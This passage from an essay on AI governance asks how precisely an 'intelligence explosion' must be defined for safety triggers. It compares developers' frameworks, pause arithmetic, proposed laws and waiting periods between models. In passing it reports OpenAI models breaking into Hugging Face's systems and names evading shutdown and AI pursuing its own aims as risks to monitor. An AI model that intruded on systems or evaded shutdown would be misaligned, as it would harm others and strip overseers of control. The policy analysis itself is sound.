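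If the new kind of AI in Byrnes's scenario gains its advantage only at scale, a small group could discover it but would need a rich company to make it powerful, and the company's preparations would be visible. A small group could surprise the world only if its method already worked extremely well on a few chips.

### Replacing "fundamental" with a number

Most of these arguments would lose nothing if their authors dropped the word "fundamental" and stated the size of the jump.

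| Argument | What "fundamental" adds | What one could measure instead |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's many small improvements | Nothing beyond size | The share of all efficiency gains that came from the largest few |
| Yudkowsky's thresholds | Nothing, since a routine improvement can cross one | How much more AI can do without human help after a small gain in ability |
| Christiano's smooth takeoff | Nothing | World output, year by year |
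| Forethought on scale | Nothing | Each method's gain at several levels of compute |
| Patel's comparison with mathematics | A limit on what AI can discover | The share of gains that came from ideas AI proposed |
| Byrnes's new kind of AI | A reason to distrust past trends | Research time and compute between the first working version and superhuman results |

In the last row, the word matters to the argument because Byrnes uses the claim before the event, to argue that trends in language models don't apply, while the measurement would be available only afterward. Shah and Bensinger disagree about the same thing when they ask whether general intelligence resembles a bigger conventional bomb or a nuclear one. No record of past gains can settle that, because the dispute is about whether the record is relevant.

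Byrnes and Greenblatt could bet on their disagreement without first agreeing on what counts as a new kind of AI. For example, each could give a probability that, before the end of 2028, some method less than a month old will let a model match the best earlier model with one four-hundredth of the training compute.

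## How precise a definition does safety planning need?

Byrnes and Greenblatt could bet on a sudden gain in efficiency without agreeing on what counts as a new kind of AI. People who plan for the dangers of advanced AI similarly need a trigger, an observation that starts an agreed action, such as stopping a training run or calling in outside inspectors. Unlike a bet, which can be settled years later, a trigger is useful only if people can tell that it has been met before the danger arrives.

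A good trigger for action is measurable, so that people with opposing interests can agree on whether it has happened. It comes early enough for the action to work, and it is hard to game, so a company can't avoid the action by changing what it measures or reports. These requirements often conflict, because the earliest signs of a change tend to be the hardest to measure, and exact numbers are often easy to game.

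| Possible trigger | Measurable? | Early enough? | Hard to game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology follows an exponential curve (Kurzweil) | Yes, once someone has chosen the curve | Gives no particular moment to act | No, the choice of curve decides the result |
| Nobody can foresee what comes next (event horizon) | Hardly | No, forecasts have to fail first | Unclear |
| The economy grows more than 20% a year (Nordhaus) | Yes | Probably not, if the explosion starts inside a few companies | Mostly |
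| One AI passes a fixed set of tests (Metaculus) | Yes | Could be years early or late | No, developers can train for the tests |
| AI surpasses people across the board, then upheaval (Wood) | Only by judgement | No | Unclear |
| AI research speeds itself up (Good) | Partly | Yes, if someone is looking | No, the companies hold the data |

Good's intelligence explosion is the most promising of these, although only the companies can see it start. It is also the version that the leading developers have written into their safety frameworks, where they say what they will do as their models become more dangerous.

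### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective 8 July 2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) each define a dangerous speed-up of AI research in two ways, by what the AI can do and by how fast progress is.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, "Critical" level |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | A superhuman research-scientist agent |
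| Pace | Twice the fastest sustained pace seen without much help from AI | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |
| What must follow | Security, monitoring and alignment work and a public risk report; a delay only in some cases | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |

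Anthropic's test of pace also requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective compute by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily be enough, because doubling the input to research may not double progress.

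These conditions are the result of several revisions. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) said that it was increasingly hard to rule out confidently that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. In April it explained that the threshold referred to the pace of progress, not the productivity of researchers. In July it changed the threshold again and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

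In its July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI made research far faster than it would otherwise be but ideas became harder to find at the same rate, leaving overall progress constant. Its reason was that the trend might continue. That is reasonable if the two effects keep cancelling out. But if a chip shortage were holding progress back, progress could accelerate suddenly when new chips arrived, and the threshold would have given no warning.

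Measurement error is a bigger problem. METR's central estimate of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, a factor of two, is almost exactly at the company's threshold, and the margin of error extends well above and below it. Only better data or a rule for doubtful cases would help with a case like this, which rewording the definition can't settle.

OpenAI's test of pace is easier to apply but comes later. Its example is an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model, made in four weeks. This implies that the original improvement took about twenty weeks. If "several months" in the test means three, OpenAI would make about three such improvements, equal to fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace, before the test was met. The test of a superhuman research scientist is supposed to give earlier warning, but *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*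 objects that OpenAI has not explained how to recognise one. It also notes that outside organisations helped to test GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but nobody outside OpenAI tested it for self-improvement.

OpenAI also has a lower level, "High", for a model that would help as much as giving every researcher in 2024 a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI must strengthen security but doesn't have to halt development.

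The third developer, Google DeepMind, relies more on judgement. Its February 2025 framework had one level for AI that substantially speeds up AI progress compared with historical rates, and another for AI that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. "Substantially" could mean 30% faster or ten times faster. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, keeps critical levels for machine-learning research and puts them in the same section as the risk that AI pursues its own aims. It also adds "Tracked Capability Levels", meant to give earlier warning. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, developers who reach a critical level must prepare a safety case, an argument that they have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and a company body must approve it before general release. *Google DeepMind's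 Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the early warnings but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

### What happens when a company crosses the line?

An exact threshold achieves little if the action that follows is optional. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level of capability. It now promises a delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model at that level, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

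The most likely situation is a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic has not promised to pause in that case, though it says it would strongly consider doing so. Its reason for the change is that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace. That is a serious argument, but it also means that a sharper definition of the threshold would have little effect on whether Anthropic stops.

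OpenAI has had to apply a Critical threshold, though for cyberattacks rather than self-improvement. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, experts disagreed about whether OpenAI had crossed that threshold. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that if the break-in didn't count, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*, 2026). Another view was that the models might first have to find a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

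In early August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused the reinforcement learning stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned run on hold, though smaller runs continued, and began to monitor all use of Astra with tools. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold.

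The episode counts in favour of written triggers, even though the threshold was vague and OpenAI did not stop all development. OpenAI acted more than three weeks before it was sure, because it treated "cannot rule out" as reason enough. It is hard to say how much of the pause was due to the threshold, though, because the company was also reacting to the break-in. Anthropic had also acted before it was sure, on a smaller scale. As it became harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed its research threshold, Anthropic committed to writing a report on sabotage risk for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, even if it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold.

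### Acting on a probability

A simple calculation shows why a company might act before it is sure. Suppose a pause costs 1 unit, an intelligence explosion that nobody has prepared for costs 50, and the pause would prevent the whole loss. If p is the probability of the explosion, pausing pays when

50p > 1, or p > 2%

A planner who uses this rule doesn't have to decide whose forecast is right. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance of an explosion before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%, but on these numbers both should want the pause. They also don't need to agree on what exactly marks the start of an explosion, as long as the probability is well above 2% under every reasonable definition.

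Less burdensome actions require even less certainty. Extra monitoring with a burden of 0.05 units would be worthwhile at a probability of 0.1% if it worked equally well. A planner can therefore start less burdensome measures on vague early signs and keep more burdensome ones for clearer evidence, which is the idea behind early-warning levels.

The 2% threshold depends heavily on how well the pause works. If the pause reduced the expected loss by only a tenth, it would save 5p and be worthwhile only if p were above 20%. Kokotajlo would still want to pause, but Erdil would not.

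The calculation also needs a definite event, because different events have different probabilities and different costs. The numbers below are invented.

| Event in the next two years | Probability | Loss without a pause | Expected loss | Worth a pause that costs 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps people build better AI | 100% | 0 | 0 | No |
| AI does all AI research, but progress barely speeds up | 40% | 1 | 0.4 | No |
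| AI progress accelerates until people can't check new models | 5% | 50 | 2.5 | Yes |

All three events have been called the start of an intelligence explosion, or could be. Someone who combines the 100% in the first row with the 50 in the last will conclude that we should accept almost any sacrifice to stop. Someone who points out that the first event has already happened harmlessly may conclude that there is nothing to fear. Both have switched events partway through the calculation. The probability and the loss must refer to the same event, even if its definition is inelegant.

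The period a probability covers also matters. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.75% chance of 15% economic growth in some year by 2100. That is above 2%, but the chance for any single year would be far below it, so it would not justify a one-year pause under this rule. A pause also needs a condition for ending. If the probability is still above 2% when the pause is over, the same rule would justify another pause, and so on indefinitely, unless the planners have said what evidence would lower the probability.

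### Is there a fire alarm?

In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (2017), Yudkowsky argues that people who wait for an agreed signal will wait too long. He starts with an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. People look at one another to judge whether there is an emergency, and because everyone is trying to look calm, they conclude that there isn't one. A fire alarm is useful because it makes leaving socially acceptable, even if it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke.

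Yudkowsky expected no such alarm for AGI. Experts often think an invention is far off until shortly before it happens, even when they are the ones about to make it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers flew. Each impressive result in AI also looks less like general intelligence once people understand how it works.

The same numbers as before show how good an alarm would have to be. Suppose the probability of an explosion is 10%. Pausing now costs 1, and never pausing costs 5 on average. A planner could instead wait for an alarm that sounds in time with probability h if an explosion is coming, and sounds falsely 10% of the time if it isn't. The expected cost of waiting is

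5(1 − h) + 0.1h + 0.09

where the first term is the loss when the alarm fails, and the other two are the cost of the pauses it causes.

| Chance that the alarm sounds in time | Expected cost of waiting for it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.64 |
| 80% | 1.17 |
| 95% | 0.44 |

Waiting for a trigger does less expected harm than pausing now only if the trigger works at least 83% of the time. No trigger in use has a record that would justify assuming that reliability. A less reliable trigger would be enough if an intelligence explosion were less likely or a pause did more harm.

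Events since 2017 have only partly supported Yudkowsky's argument. Some signals have changed the minds of people who had strong reasons not to listen. In September, Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to call for slower progress, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. The leaders of several rival companies backed the call. But many people who now see a danger still disagree about how to respond. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible and an international deal, while Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

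Acting now on loose criteria, as someone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument may want to do, risks permitting too much or forbidding too much. A company that decides for itself what "superhuman" means can always conclude that its model falls just short, and a government can use an equally vague word to ban harmless things. The harm from forbidding too much grows with the penalty. A false alarm does little harm if it leads to two weeks of extra monitoring, but nobody should go to prison because of one.

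### Writing the line into law

The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines one of the loosest definitions with the heaviest penalties. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026, before releasing its full text (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

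The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions, and a system that meets either is illegal. The first covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across many domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is closer to most definitions of AGI than of superintelligence, because matching people is enough. It also doesn't specify which people the AI must match. Current models outperform the average person on a very broad range of written tasks, but they don't outperform the best expert at everything, so the same model could be legal or illegal depending on whom it is compared with.

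The second definition covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It describes the actual danger much better, but no court could observe that ability directly unless a system used it. Prosecutors would have to argue from tests of narrower skills.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill also outlaws systems with certain "precursor" traits, and that existing AI has them. The first definition alone makes the objection plausible. A supporter could reply that only a ban on precursors would come early enough, since a ban that takes effect when superintelligence exists may be impossible to enforce. That is a good argument for regulating precursors, but a weaker one for criminalising them all. The summary offers a better model in the duties of the new regulator, which would watch for specific abilities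 that testers can look for, such as evading shutdown commands or conducting unauthorised cyberattacks, and supervise their removal.

The draft SAFE AI Act would instead allow the government to require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Enforcing such limits would require an official measure of capability. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Pachocki has proposed perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity is precise and hard to improve by accident, but it misses whatever models learn after pretraining, so perplexity alone would have shown almost no progress between GPT-4o and o3. A company under a limit based only on perplexity would also have a reason to shift its effort to the stages of training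 that perplexity doesn't measure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published a week later, supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that perplexity would be only one of several tests, and that OpenAI has not yet specified where the first limit should be or what evidence a developer would need to go past it.

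The US government has made the vocabulary less useful. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", though according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) it did not change the legal definition. The administration's term now covers even spam filters, while the Sanders bill uses "superintelligence" for something to be destroyed. Any law that relies on the word will therefore have to include its own definition.

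### A waiting period instead of a definition

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive avoids most of these problems by proposing a waiting period that starts when a training run ends. After training a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next, so nobody would have to decide whether an intelligence explosion had begun. If each generation of AI builds the next, the wait would slow each step. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists this among five principles for legislation, as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

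The weak point is "much stronger". If the rule applied to gains of five points on a capability index, for example, a company could train a series of models that each gained four and never have to wait. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Anthropic's voluntary version, which closes this gap by covering every model that advances the frontier. But that version lasts only 14 days and applies only to research meant to improve the capabilities of future models, which can be hard to separate from research on making them safe.

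The larger doubt is whether the wait would delay superintelligence enough. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested this in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are this short because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two. If the delay stayed in proportion to the wait, gaining one year would require a wait of almost six months for each new model. Häggström calls the 14-day promise inadequate, and Lifland thinks that many years of slower progress are necessary to make the risk very small.

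These criticisms concern the length of the wait, not its trigger. The trigger is clearer than any threshold in the companies' frameworks, and it comes earlier. A government that had adopted the waiting period could lengthen it later without debating again what to measure.

### Would the triggers survive a new kind of AI?

The waiting period assumes that training ends. If models could keep learning deeply while they work, there might be no finished model to start counting from, and the rule would miss the fastest kind of self-improvement. Other triggers also depend on present methods. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training on that scale is easy to check and hard to hide while the best models need enormous amounts of compute, but the threshold would fail if Byrnes is right that a brain-like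 AI could become superintelligent on a few chips. Perplexity would mean little for a system that doesn't learn by predicting text.

Thresholds based on ability or pace are more robust. An AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers would cross the company's threshold however it worked, and so would a doubling in the pace of progress. The tests that companies use to detect such an ability are less robust, since they are designed around the strengths and weaknesses of language models. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on a fixed list of tests, partly because such a list could miss new risks, and instead required a positive argument that a model was still far from the threshold. Putting the burden of proof on the developer helps with surprises, but not if the developer argues that past trends will continue, because a fundamental breakthrough would break those trends.

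Pace is the most general measure, but also the slowest to give a result. Byrnes's highest estimate for the step from first impressive results to superintelligence is thirty person-years. Thirty researchers could do that work in a year, and a large team of AI researchers could perhaps do it in days. If it took days, OpenAI's "several months" of sustained speed would be far too long to wait.

A rule could cover part of this gap by requiring developers to tell a regulator, in confidence, whenever a new method matches their best earlier model with a small fraction of the compute, say a hundredth. Each report would take little effort, so false alarms would hardly matter, and nobody would have to decide whether the method was fundamental. The rule would work best for a breakthrough inside a large company. A small group that nobody was watching might not know that the rule applied to it, and under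 Byrnes's assumptions it might have superintelligence before anyone asked about its work.
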